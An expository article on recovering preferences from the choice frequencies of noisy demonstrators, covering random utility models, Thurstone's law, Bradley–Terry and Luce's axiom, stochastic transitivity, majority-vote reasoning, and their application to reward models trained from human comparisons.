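# Recovering preferences from choice frequencies of a noisy demonstrator

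## What choice frequencies are and what they are asked to reveal

A diner offered soup or salad on a hundred days might choose soup on seventy of them. An option's choice frequency is the share of occasions on which someone chooses it from a given set, here 70% for soup. Its choice probability is the value that this share approaches as the number of occasions grows. Economists, psychologists and builders of AI systems use choice frequencies to infer what people value. They want to know whether the diner values soup more than salad, sometimes by how much, and what the diner would choose from a new menu. The demonstrator is the person or population whose choices they observe, and it is noisy if it does not always make the same choice from the same options.

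### Revealed preference and its difficulty

The classical method, which economists call revealed preference and trace to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, does not allow for the thirty salads. If someone takes soup when salad is also on offer, the observer concludes that soup is at least as good for that person. Enough such observations, if consistent, give a ranking of everything on the menu. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out how much of economics relies on this inference, both to predict behaviour in new situations and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. The inference assumes that choice is deterministic, so one observed choice between two options is taken to settle how the person ranks them.

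People often give different answers when asked the same question more than once. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had subjects choose between pairs of lotteries and asked each question three times. When other questions separated the repeats, 90% of the subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repeats came in a row, and the subjects knew they would, 71% still did. Nearly all of this variation occurred on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. With prizes ten times as large, half the subjects still varied their answer to a question from the main experiment. The variation was not limited to gambling, since 34% varied their answers when choosing between sums of money at different dates and 42% when dividing money among participants.

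*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) sets out the main ways a theorist can respond when a subject reverses a choice between apparently the same options. One is to keep the theory as a standard of good choice and call every departure from it the subject's mistake. Another is to deny that the options were really the same, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. A third is to treat every reversal as a sign of indifference, although Davidson and Marschak expected this to imply that people are indifferent between almost everything. The remaining responses take the choice frequencies as the evidence.

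### Mosteller and Nogee's experiment

Mosteller and Nogee (1951) did this with real money in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that their subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who received a dollar at the start of each session to gamble with. A card showed a hand of poker dice and a prize. Subjects could refuse the gamble and neither win nor lose, or accept it and roll five dice, winning the prize if the roll beat the hand and losing five cents if it did not. They knew the odds and faced the same gambles repeatedly.

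Mosteller and Nogee wanted to find gambles to which each subject was indifferent. Indifference is hard to observe because people either accept a bet or turn it down. Mosteller and Nogee therefore borrowed a rule from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had ranked lights by brightness according to which one a subject picked more than half the time. They counted a subject as indifferent to a gamble if the subject accepted it exactly half the times it was offered.

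Each indifference point then gave one equation. Under expected utility theory, people weight the utility of each outcome, a number for how much they value it, by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose no change has a utility of 0 and losing five cents has a utility of −1. If the chance of winning is w and the prize is x, refusing is worth 0 and accepting is worth w·u(x) − (1 − w). These are equal when a subject is indifferent, so u(x) = (1 − w)/w. A prize that makes a subject indifferent at an even chance of winning therefore has a utility of 1, and one that does so at a one-in-three chance has a utility of 2. Mosteller and Nogee used seven hands of different strength to obtain seven points on each subject's utility curve. The students' curves tended to flatten as the sums grew, which indicates risk aversion, while the guardsmen's tended to steepen.

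The choices away from the indifference points have proved at least as important. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, reproduce the graph for one subject. The acceptance rate rises gradually with the prize and crosses one half a little above ten cents, the prize at which the gamble was fair. Expected utility theory on its own predicts a sudden jump at the crossing point, with no acceptances below it and no refusals above. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which subjects did not always take the option with the higher estimated utility, but took it more often the larger the difference in utility. This pattern tested the utility scale because the scale was built only from the near-even gambles, so the other decisions could have contradicted it.

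So a choice frequency seems to indicate both the direction and the strength of a preference. Davidson and Marschak noticed a limit to this. People always take six cents over five cents, and they also always take a large sum over nothing, so both frequencies are 100% even though the differences in value are very unequal. Frequencies are informative about the size of a difference only when people sometimes choose the other option.

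### Utility, random utility and identification

A stochastic choice function is the idealised form of such a record. For every pair of options x and y in the data, it gives the probability p(x, y) that the demonstrator chooses x over y, with p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1. For the diner, p(soup, salad) = 0.7.

The utilities behind the record can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal utilities express only order, so assigning 2 to soup and 1 to salad means the same as assigning 100 and 1. With cardinal utilities, the relative sizes of differences also matter, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Mosteller and Nogee wanted to measure cardinal utility, so they could set two values arbitrarily but had to measure the rest.

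In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, random noise raises or lowers it on each occasion, and the demonstrator takes whichever option comes out higher. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the model in terms of the difference between two options. On each occasion, the realized difference is drawn from a distribution with mean u(x) − u(y), and the demonstrator takes x when the draw is positive. The probability of choosing x is then the share of the distribution above zero, while the preference is the sign of the mean. The logistic and normal models, the usual ones in applied work, let an observer infer the preference from choice frequencies by assuming a shape for the distribution. With no assumption about its shape, choice frequencies alone reveal no preference.

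This is an identification problem. A quantity is identified if, under the assumptions made, only one value of it fits unlimited data of the given kind. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define revealed preference for noisy choices similarly. Given a class of models, the data reveal a preference for x over y if u(x) is at least as high as u(y) in every model in the class that reproduces the choice probabilities.

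The dice experiment provides an example. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that Mosteller and Nogee had to assume that subjects took the stated odds at face value. Suppose a subject stakes 5 cents on a one-in-three chance of winning and is indifferent when the prize is 11 cents, where 10 would be fair. If losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, Mosteller and Nogee's assumption gives 11 cents a utility of 2. It would be 2.2 if utility were proportional to money, so the subject's utility curve bends. Alternatively, utility could be proportional to money and the subject could treat the chance of winning as p, where 11p = 5(1 − p). This gives p = 0.3125, slightly below one third. Both accounts fit the indifference point. Khaw and colleagues add a third, in which utility is also proportional to money, but people perceive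 sums of money imprecisely and their best response is to demand better than fair odds.

Offering the gamble another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the 11 cents but would not rule out any of these accounts. A different kind of choice can help distinguish them. If a subject is equally willing to bet on an event and against it, they treat the event as having an even chance, whatever its true odds. Davidson and his colleagues used such events in their own gambles, which let them measure utility first and then use it to measure subjective probability.

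### Three readings of one split

Random utility models don't specify what the random part represents, but the meaning of the estimated utilities depends on it. Suppose a canteen must decide whether to drop soup or salad from its menu, or keep both. Its records show that people chose soup at 70 of 100 lunches and salad at the other 30, but not who chose which.

Perhaps the record belongs to one diner who prefers soup every day and sometimes misreads the board or reaches for the wrong tray. The thirty salads are then slips. What the diner values is soup, on all hundred days, and the canteen would do this diner a favour by dropping the salad. (This takes for granted that slips are the minority. If the layout of the counter steers people towards the soup, the seventy may contain most of the mistakes, and the error is systematic.)

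The diner's tastes may instead change with the weather, in which case none of the hundred choices is a mistake. Soup is worth more on seventy days and salad on thirty, so dropping either dish makes the diner worse off on some days. We can't tell from the frequencies alone which loss is smaller. If soup is better by 1 unit on each of its seventy days and salad is better by 4 units on each of its thirty, soup's average advantage over salad is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and a canteen that can keep only one dish should keep the salad.

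The record could also come from a hundred different people who ate one lunch each, seventy of whom always want soup and thirty of whom always want salad. The split then comes from real differences between people, which economists call heterogeneity, rather than from slips or changing tastes. "What is valued" has a different answer for each group, and any single ranking of the dishes requires a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. If the record included names, we could identify this case, because each person's choices would be constant. Telling slips from changing tastes is harder, since both occur within one person and produce the same record.

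They can also occur together. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, consider a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. Their imaginary decision maker's attitude to risk varies, and the certain $5 is the better option on 60% of occasions. They then add slips, which are more common when the two options are close in utility, and the decision maker ends up taking the gamble 53% of the time. This happens because the gamble, when it is better, is often much better, so slips are rare, while the certain $5 tends to be only slightly better when it is the better option. An observer who went by the majority of choices would describe a usually risk-averse person as risk-seeking.

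Agranov and Ortoleva found signs that some people vary their choices deliberately. Most subjects who gave different answers when a question was repeated several times in a row said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge, and 29% of all subjects paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide. A diner like that splits their choices 70/30 because they want the mixture, not because they make errors or their tastes change. Agranov and Ortoleva's case against the other explanations depends on the explicit assumption that tastes don't change from one repeat to the next. A model in which tastes shift even between back-to-back questions would also fit their data.

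### Choices as data for AI systems

In reward learning, an AI system uses the same backward inference to work out a goal from what people do or say they prefer. The counterpart of utility is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action available in each situation. The data come in two main forms. In the first, the system observes actions over time, such as a driver's steering and braking through a whole journey. Each action is a choice between entire futures, because braking now changes which options the driver has a second later. The second form is the paired comparison, in which a person sees two items side by side, such as two video clips of a robot or two written answers, and picks the better one.

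Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of such comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater marks the one they prefer. The developers use many such judgements to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They tune it so that a larger gap in score means a higher probability that raters pick the higher-scoring answer. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. The reward model plays the role of the utility function. But a given pair of answers seldom goes to the same rater twice, so nobody observes its choice frequency directly. Fitting the reward model pools judgements across similar pairs and many raters, so slips, passing moods and disagreement between raters all affect the scores.

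More data would remove only some of this uncertainty. If the record shows soup at 70 of 100 lunches and the lunches are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of choosing soup is about 61% to 79%. With ten thousand lunches, the interval would shrink to about one percentage point either side of the estimate. Whether the salads were slips, changes of taste or other people's lunches is a problem of identification. More data of the same kind can't solve it, because each explanation would fit a longer record as well as it fits the short one.

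The central question about noisy demonstrators is which assumptions about their errors let us learn what people value from enough choices, and when those errors are systematic. If they are systematic, more choices only make a wrong answer more precise.

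## From utility differences to choice frequencies

Most models of noisy choice assume that the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their utilities. The link function converts this difference into a probability. An observer who knows the link function can invert it to get a utility difference from a choice frequency. Psychologists, statisticians and economists arrived at nearly the same link function in different ways, and builders of AI systems adopted it from them.

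### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that observers judge the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. Its average is the specimen's scale value S, and its standard deviation σ measures how ambiguous the specimen is. On each occasion the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The law is then

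S₁ − S₂ = z₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂),

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations and z₁₂ converts the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1 into standard deviations of a normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.61 for 73%, about 1.64 for 95%).

In this general form, the law has too many unknowns. If every pair has its own r, each new frequency adds another unknown, so more judgments cannot determine the scale. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all specimens have the same σ and that r is zero. With σ as the unit of measurement, S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × z₁₂, so the difference can be calculated from the frequency alone. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

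The normal curve was partly a convention, because Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the fluctuations normal. He argued that this definition was testable, since one spacing has to work for all the specimens at once. He also suggested trying other curves.

### The logistic form from Luce's axiom

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons gives each option a positive strength v and sets

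p(x, y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)).

A chess player of strength 3 thus beats a player of strength 1 in 75% of games. The model carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929, which called the numbers "playing strengths". If we define utility as the logarithm of strength, u = log v, the formula becomes

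p(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the logistic curve. It equals one half when the utilities are equal and flattens towards 0 and 1 as they move apart.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about choice frequencies, without assuming fluctuating impressions. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing x rather than y don't depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad when those are the only dishes, that ratio should stay the same when the canteen adds a sandwich. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

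If no option's probability is exactly 0 or 1, the axiom implies the Bradley–Terry formula. Let v(x) be the odds of x against a fixed reference option r. By the axiom, these odds are the same in a menu that contains x, y and r, so the odds of x against y in that menu are v(x)/v(y). The axiom also implies that removing r leaves these odds unchanged, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula for x and y. The same reasoning covers a menu of any size, where the probability of x is v(x) divided by the sum of v over all options on the menu.

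### The logistic form from Gumbel noise

A random utility model can produce the same probabilities. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory ...*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. As in Thurstone's model, each option has a fixed utility plus independent noise, but the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. The Gumbel distribution is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and a draw from it falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

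A Gumbel draw equals −log Y, where Y is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. So if v = e^u, the realized utility u + noise equals log(v/Y), and the option with the highest realized utility has the smallest Y/v. Since Y/v is an exponential waiting time with rate v, the choice works like a row of alarm clocks, one per option, where each clock rings at random at its own rate v and the demonstrator takes the option whose clock rings first. The probability density for clock i to ring at time t, with all the others still silent, is vᵢe^(−Vt), where V is the sum of all the rates. Integrating over t gives vᵢ/V, which is Luce's formula.

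Yellott also proved how far the converse holds. If the data include only choices between pairs, other noise distributions yield exactly the same probabilities, but once they include choices from three options, Gumbel noise is the only independent and identically distributed noise that does. To explain why the Gumbel distribution is special, Yellott described a subject who can choose among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the experimenter instead puts out ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

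The economist Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into applied economics. In Access Magazine he recalled noticing in the mid-1960s that people with different tastes switch between options at different prices, so a population's choices look probabilistic even if each person is perfectly consistent. McFadden (1976) observes in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to an experimenter who draws a new person for each choice, so the logistic formula fits both cases.

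### One link function for every pair

Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model are both Fechnerian models, named after Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics. In a Fechnerian model, there are utilities u and a single increasing function F such that p(x, y) = F(u(x) − u(y)) for every pair, with F(−d) = 1 − F(d). F is a normal cumulative distribution function in Case V and a logistic one in Bradley–Terry. Using the same F for every pair is a strong assumption, because it means that a given difference in utility produces the same choice frequency whether the options are two handwriting samples or a poem and a bicycle.

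It also makes the model testable, because utility differences add. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. In the logistic model the odds multiply. The odds of A over B are 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7, and the odds of B over C are the same, so the odds of A over C are 2.7² ≈ 7.3 and A should beat C 88% of the time. In the normal model the z-values add, giving 0.613 + 0.613 = 1.226, which corresponds to 89%. The table shows how often each model predicts an upset, meaning that C beats A.

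| A beats B, and B beats C | C beats A, logistic | C beats A, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 30.6% |
| 73% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| 95% | 0.28% | 0.05% |

Near the middle, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. Even if the 73% were known exactly, a gap of one percentage point would reach two standard errors only after about four thousand contests between A and C. In the last row, the logistic model predicts 28 upsets in ten thousand contests and the normal model predicts 5. The choice of model therefore matters most for lopsided pairs, where data on upsets are scarcest. It also affects the inferred utilities. If C beats A 0.28% of the time, the logistic curve puts A and C two 95% steps apart, and the normal curve only about 1.7.

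### The arbitrary zero and unit

Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the differences, so it changes none of the predicted frequencies. The data therefore determine utilities only up to an added constant, which analysts choose by convention. The usual conventions, according to Fang and colleagues, are to set one option's utility to zero or to make all the utilities sum to zero.

The unit of utility is also arbitrary unless the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. Let β, the inverse temperature, measure how strongly utility differences govern choice, so that p(x, y) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the better option almost always. Doubling β and halving all the utilities leaves these probabilities unchanged. The usual solution is to set β to 1, which measures utility relative to the noise. A difference of one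 unit then means that the demonstrator chooses the better option about 73% of the time.

A Fechnerian model with a known F identifies ratios of utility differences, so it gives cardinal utility. It doesn't allow us to compare the strength of preferences between demonstrators. If Ann picks soup over salad 90% of the time and Ben does so 60% of the time, Ann may have a stronger preference, or Ben may be more careless.

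### Intensity read from frequency

Noise can be informative, because a demonstrator who never erred would reveal only the order of the options. If A beats B 60% of the time and C beats D 90% of the time, the utility difference between C and D is 5.4 times as large as that between A and B under the logistic model, and 5.1 times as large under the normal model.

The inference depends on the assumption that all the options are equally noisy, and Thurstone himself showed what happens without it. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three handwriting samples, where B is one and a half times as ambiguous as A, and C is one and a half times as ambiguous as B. He placed B one of A's standard deviations above A, and C one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although C's lead over B is one and a half times as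 large as B's lead over A. Thurstone thought that equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for metal cylinders that differ only in weight, and doubtful for English compositions. (His noise is at least symmetric. Lopsided noise can even reverse the inferred order.)

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a similar objection to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same value. Davidson and Marschak's example of the five and six cents has the same structure, but confusing small improvements with large ones does more harm here, because training a model involves trade-offs between requests. In one training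 run that they tracked, the average loss improved, but the loss on 27% of the test requests was worse at the end than at the start.

Real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers, so a reward model has to pool similar pairs. It therefore works from the choice frequency across a group of similar pairs, and the size of the utility difference this frequency implies depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

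Their formal result is an identification failure. Suppose one language model is better at request 1 and another is better at request 2, and two developers agree on which answer to each request is better but disagree about which request matters more. The developers would label every comparison identically, so no algorithm that uses only the labels can pick the right model for both developers. The proof assumes noiseless labels. With noisy labels and a known link function, repeated comparisons could in principle distinguish the two developers, so in that case the conclusion depends heavily on the argument about near-100% frequencies.

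Whitfill and Slocum propose asking for intensity directly instead. Five labellers stated how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing. In one experiment, labellers compared two models that differed on only three requests, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. The standard method, direct preference optimization, trains a language model on comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. It favoured the labeller's preferred model in 83% of 401 cases, and a version trained on the stated payments did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the scores were 33% and 92%.

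With full-scale training on the same payment data, both methods gave the preferred answer about equally often on new requests (51.1% and 51.6%). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted requests by the stated payments, the standard method scored 52.8% and theirs scored 56.7%. On questions of style, the standard method did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. So the extra information seems to have changed which requests the model got right more than how many. In a simulation, their method earned 50% more reward, but it received exact differences in reward while the standard method received only their signs, so the simulation does not test how much noisy choices would have revealed about preference intensity.

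They also count it against Bradley–Terry that the payments do not follow a logistic distribution, but this evidence is weak. The model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise around a single pair's difference, whereas the distribution of differences across a dataset depends on which pairs someone put into it.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review. His example used recordings of classical music, but it became famous as a story about buses, which Blavatskyy (2023) retells. A commuter takes the car half the time and the blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. One would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the remaining trips between the buses. But Luce's axiom keeps the odds of car against blue bus at one to one, and the red bus is as good as the blue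 one, so the model predicts one third for each, which cuts the car's trips by a third.

Replacing the logistic curve with another one does not help. McFadden works through a version with a pony and two bicycles that differ in colour. People choose each option half the time from any pair, but from all three they choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. If choice probabilities depended only on each option's average utility, people would also have to choose the pony more often than a bicycle when offered just those two, and they do not. The model has to represent similarity. In a random utility model this means correlated noise, so that whatever raises the value of one bicycle on a given day also raises the value of the other. Thurstone's general law allows for this through the correlation r, which Case V sets to zero.

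Paired comparisons alone would never reveal the mistake here, because three frequencies of 50% fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly with equal utilities. An observer who saw only choices from the full menu would instead conclude that the pony's utility was higher than either bicycle's by log 2, or about 0.7 units, and further choices from that menu would support the same conclusion. Testing Luce's axiom fully requires choices from every possible menu, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* notes is often infeasible in experiments and surveys.

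### Stochastic transitivity

Paired comparisons can expose other failures. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least half the time. Under the same premise, strong stochastic transitivity requires that x beat z at least as often as the larger of the other two frequencies. Every Fechnerian model implies the strong condition, because F is increasing and the utility difference between x and z is the sum of the other two differences. If both of those are zero or positive, their sum is at least as large as either. A violation therefore rules out every increasing link function, so the observer can test the condition without knowing F.

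Similarity between options produces violations of the strong condition. Suppose people are evenly split between the pony and a bicycle, and we add a bell to the bicycle. When offered the bicycle with or without the bell, say 99% of people take the one with it. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires at least 99% to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony, but a bell is unlikely to win over even half of the people who wanted a pony. The bell is a small improvement that is easy to see between the two bicycles because they are otherwise identical.

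In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for violations of the weak condition. He used five gambles that ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, in steps of one twenty-fourth and 25 cents. Subjects tended to take the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked almost the same, but many switched to the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky selected eight subjects who had shown this tendency in a preliminary session and gave them each pair twenty times. He concluded that most of them chose in a cycle, which no assignment of utilities can reproduce, whatever the link function.

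Later re-analyses weakened the conclusion. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that, with a statistical test suited to the hypothesis, only one of the eight subjects significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that even a real violation would not show that anyone had intransitive preferences. A diner might rank soup over salad over pasta on a third of days, salad over pasta over soup on another third, and pasta over soup over salad on the rest. Each day's ranking is transitive, but over the year the diner prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup, each on two thirds of days. Regenwetter and his colleagues found that data from many studies designed to provoke intransitive choice fit this kind of variation between transitive rankings.

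On that account the demonstrator can still be rational, but a single utility scale still can't represent its preferences. Fang and colleagues explain the general limitation by counting. Among n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise frequencies, which the Bradley–Terry model has to fit with n − 1 free utilities. For ten options, that is 45 frequencies and nine utilities. Using fewer utilities than frequencies lets the model predict choices between pairs that nobody has compared, but its predictions go wrong when preferences have more structure than one scale can hold.

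### From choices to reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry model to reward learning at the scale of modern neural networks. A person watched two one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and a clip's utility was its total reward. The probability of preferring clip 1 was the logistic function of clip 1's utility minus clip 2's. The network adjusted its rewards to maximize the probability of the recorded answers, while a second network learned to choose actions that led to high reward. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs the person could not compare. Comparisons don't determine the zero of the reward scale, so they shifted the rewards to average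 zero. They also gave the rewards a constant spread.

They changed the link function in one respect. The logistic curve implies that errors disappear as the difference between two clips grows, whereas people press the wrong key at some constant rate however obvious the answer. So the model assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which gives

p = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the difference in total reward. The predicted frequency now stays between 5% and 95%. Suppose someone picks the wrong clip when d is 8. The plain logistic model gives this answer a probability of about 1 in 3,000, and fitting it would pull the rewards a long way towards each other. With the allowance its probability is about 1 in 20, and one slip has much less influence.

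The allowance also changes the utility difference inferred from a given frequency. If a clip is chosen 90% of the time, its utility is 2.2 units higher than the other clip's in the plain model and 2.8 units higher with the 10% allowance. With the allowance, no finite difference corresponds to a frequency of 95%. Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% rather than estimating it from the answers.

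With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in simulated robotics, and 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The method could learn about the relative sizes of rewards even without noise in the answers. In parallel tests, a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and its answers usually worked at least as well as the human ones. One reason may be that a clip's value is the sum of its rewards. If a demonstrator who never errs prefers a clip with three small rewards to a clip with one large reward, the choice shows that the large reward is worth less than the three small ones together.

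Training on human answers worked worst on the Atari game Qbert, where the system failed to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to judge. Errors of that kind depend on what the clips show, so a fixed rate of random answers does not describe them.

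## When a majority of choices reveals a preference

An observer who only wants to know which of two options a demonstrator prefers might not need a link function. The observer could offer the same choice many times and infer that the demonstrator prefers the option chosen more often.

### The argument from averaging

Trusting the majority requires three assumptions. On each occasion, the demonstrator chooses the better option with a probability above one half. The errors are independent, so an error on one occasion does not make an error on another more likely. The same preference also lies behind every choice. Under these assumptions, as choices accumulate, the share that favours the better option settles at a value above one half, and the probability that the majority favours it approaches 1.

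The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 as a theorem about juries. Each juror votes for the correct verdict with probability p, and the majority decides. The expected share of correct votes among n jurors is p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 101 jurors and p = 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.049, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls about two standard deviations below 0.6. The majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for 11 jurors and 60% for one. The same numbers apply to a diner who chooses between soup and salad at 101 lunches and picks the dish they prefer with probability 0.6 each time.

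A majority is much less reliable when p is only slightly above one half. At p = 0.51, a majority of 101 votes is right only 58% of the time, and reaching 98% takes about 10,500 votes. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin over one half, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many votes. When p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding votes makes a correct majority less likely. At p = 0.4, a majority of 101 votes is wrong 98% of the time.

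### Errors that recur on the same questions

Suppose people are right 80% of the time on 70% of questions and 40% of the time on the other 30%. Their average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. The majority of a very large crowd is right on the questions where people do better than chance and wrong on the others, so it is right on only 70% of questions. A majority of 101 people does slightly better, at about 71%, because it is still occasionally right on the harder questions. If every answer instead had an independent 68% chance of being right, a majority of 101 would almost never be wrong.

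Independence fails here because the errors cluster. An observer who does not know whether a question is hard should expect any given answer to be wrong with probability 32%. After seeing one wrong answer, the observer should suspect that the question is hard and expect the next answer to be wrong with probability 42.5%. One could also say that the errors are independent within each question, and that on 30% of questions people choose the worse option more often than the better one. Either way, the majority is reliable only on questions where accuracy exceeds one half, and average accuracy doesn't tell us how many questions meet this condition. People who are right 99% of the time on 55% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest also average 68%, but their majorities are right on only 55% of questions.

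Dependence can also arise between one person's successive choices. Someone who hedges might take the salad today because they took the soup yesterday. Economists usually assume there is no such dependence when they estimate preferences from laboratory data. Wilcox (2024) tested this assumption in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*. Each of 204 subjects made 100 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery, in two blocks of fifty. Twelve target pairs appeared in both blocks. Each target came immediately after a pair in which the riskier lottery looked attractive in one block, and after a pair in which the safer lottery looked attractive in the other. Subjects therefore often faced the same target once after a risky choice and once after a safe one.

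If choices were independent, the preceding choice would not affect the next one. Some subjects repeated themselves, choosing the riskier target only after a risky choice, and others alternated. Repetition exceeded alternation by 0.7 target pairs in a hundred, with a standard error of 0.8, so Wilcox could not reject independence. The data also give some support to the premise that preferences are stable. Several earlier studies found that subjects became more risk averse during a session, but here the share of risky choices barely differed between the blocks.

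This eases concerns about memory and mood in experiments of this kind, but it does not test for errors that recur each time a subject faces the same question. If a feature of a target pair misled a subject in both blocks, the two errors would look exactly like a stable preference. Experiments on shared biases suggest that such features are common.

### Noise of any shape

The premise that people choose the better option more than half the time requires more than errors that cancel out on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if an observer assumes only that the noise averages zero and that its distribution has no gaps, choice probabilities reveal no preference between any two options. They do not claim the result as their own, and describe it as well known among specialists but rarely stated.

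The preference in their model is the sign of the mean difference, which a few large differences can reverse. Suppose a demonstrator chooses x over y 90% of the time, and the realized difference in those cases is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so x is better by 1 on average. In the other 10% of cases, the difference is spread evenly between −20 and 0, so y is better by 10 on average. The mean is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the demonstrator prefers y. If the rare differences were larger still, the same could be true of a demonstrator who chose x 99% of the time.

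Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which a standard economic model produces noise this lopsided. Option x is a lottery ticket that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. Option y is a sure payment of 1, which equals the ticket's average payout. The agent maximises expected utility, and the utility of an amount m is m^α. The agent is risk averse when α is below 1, because each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, and likes risk when α is above 1. The agent's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, with α equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4.

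The sure payment has a utility of 1^α = 1 whatever α is. The ticket has a utility of (1/20) × 20^α = 20^(α − 1). The realized difference is therefore

20^(α − 1) − 1,

which is positive when α is above 1. This happens on 40% of occasions, so the agent buys the ticket 40% of the time and takes the sure payment 60% of the time.

To find the mean, average the difference over all values of α:

(20^0.4 − 20^(−0.6)) / ln 20 − 1 ≈ (3.31 − 0.17) / 3.00 − 1 ≈ 0.05.

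The ticket has the higher mean utility, although the agent usually turns it down. When the agent is risk averse, the ticket is worse by 0.54 on average and by at most 0.83. When the agent likes risk, the ticket is better by 0.93 on average and by as much as 2.31. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers the sure payment, and observing more choices would make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

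### The mean or the median

Calling this conclusion wrong assumes that the preference is the sign of the mean difference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues defend this assumption because the mean equals u(x) − u(y), which is what revealed preference theory is meant to recover, and they see no obvious relevance in other statistics. But this equality follows from their assumption that the noise has a mean of zero. Assuming a median of zero instead would reverse the preference in the example, because the agent's median α is 0.9, at which the ticket is worse by 0.26.

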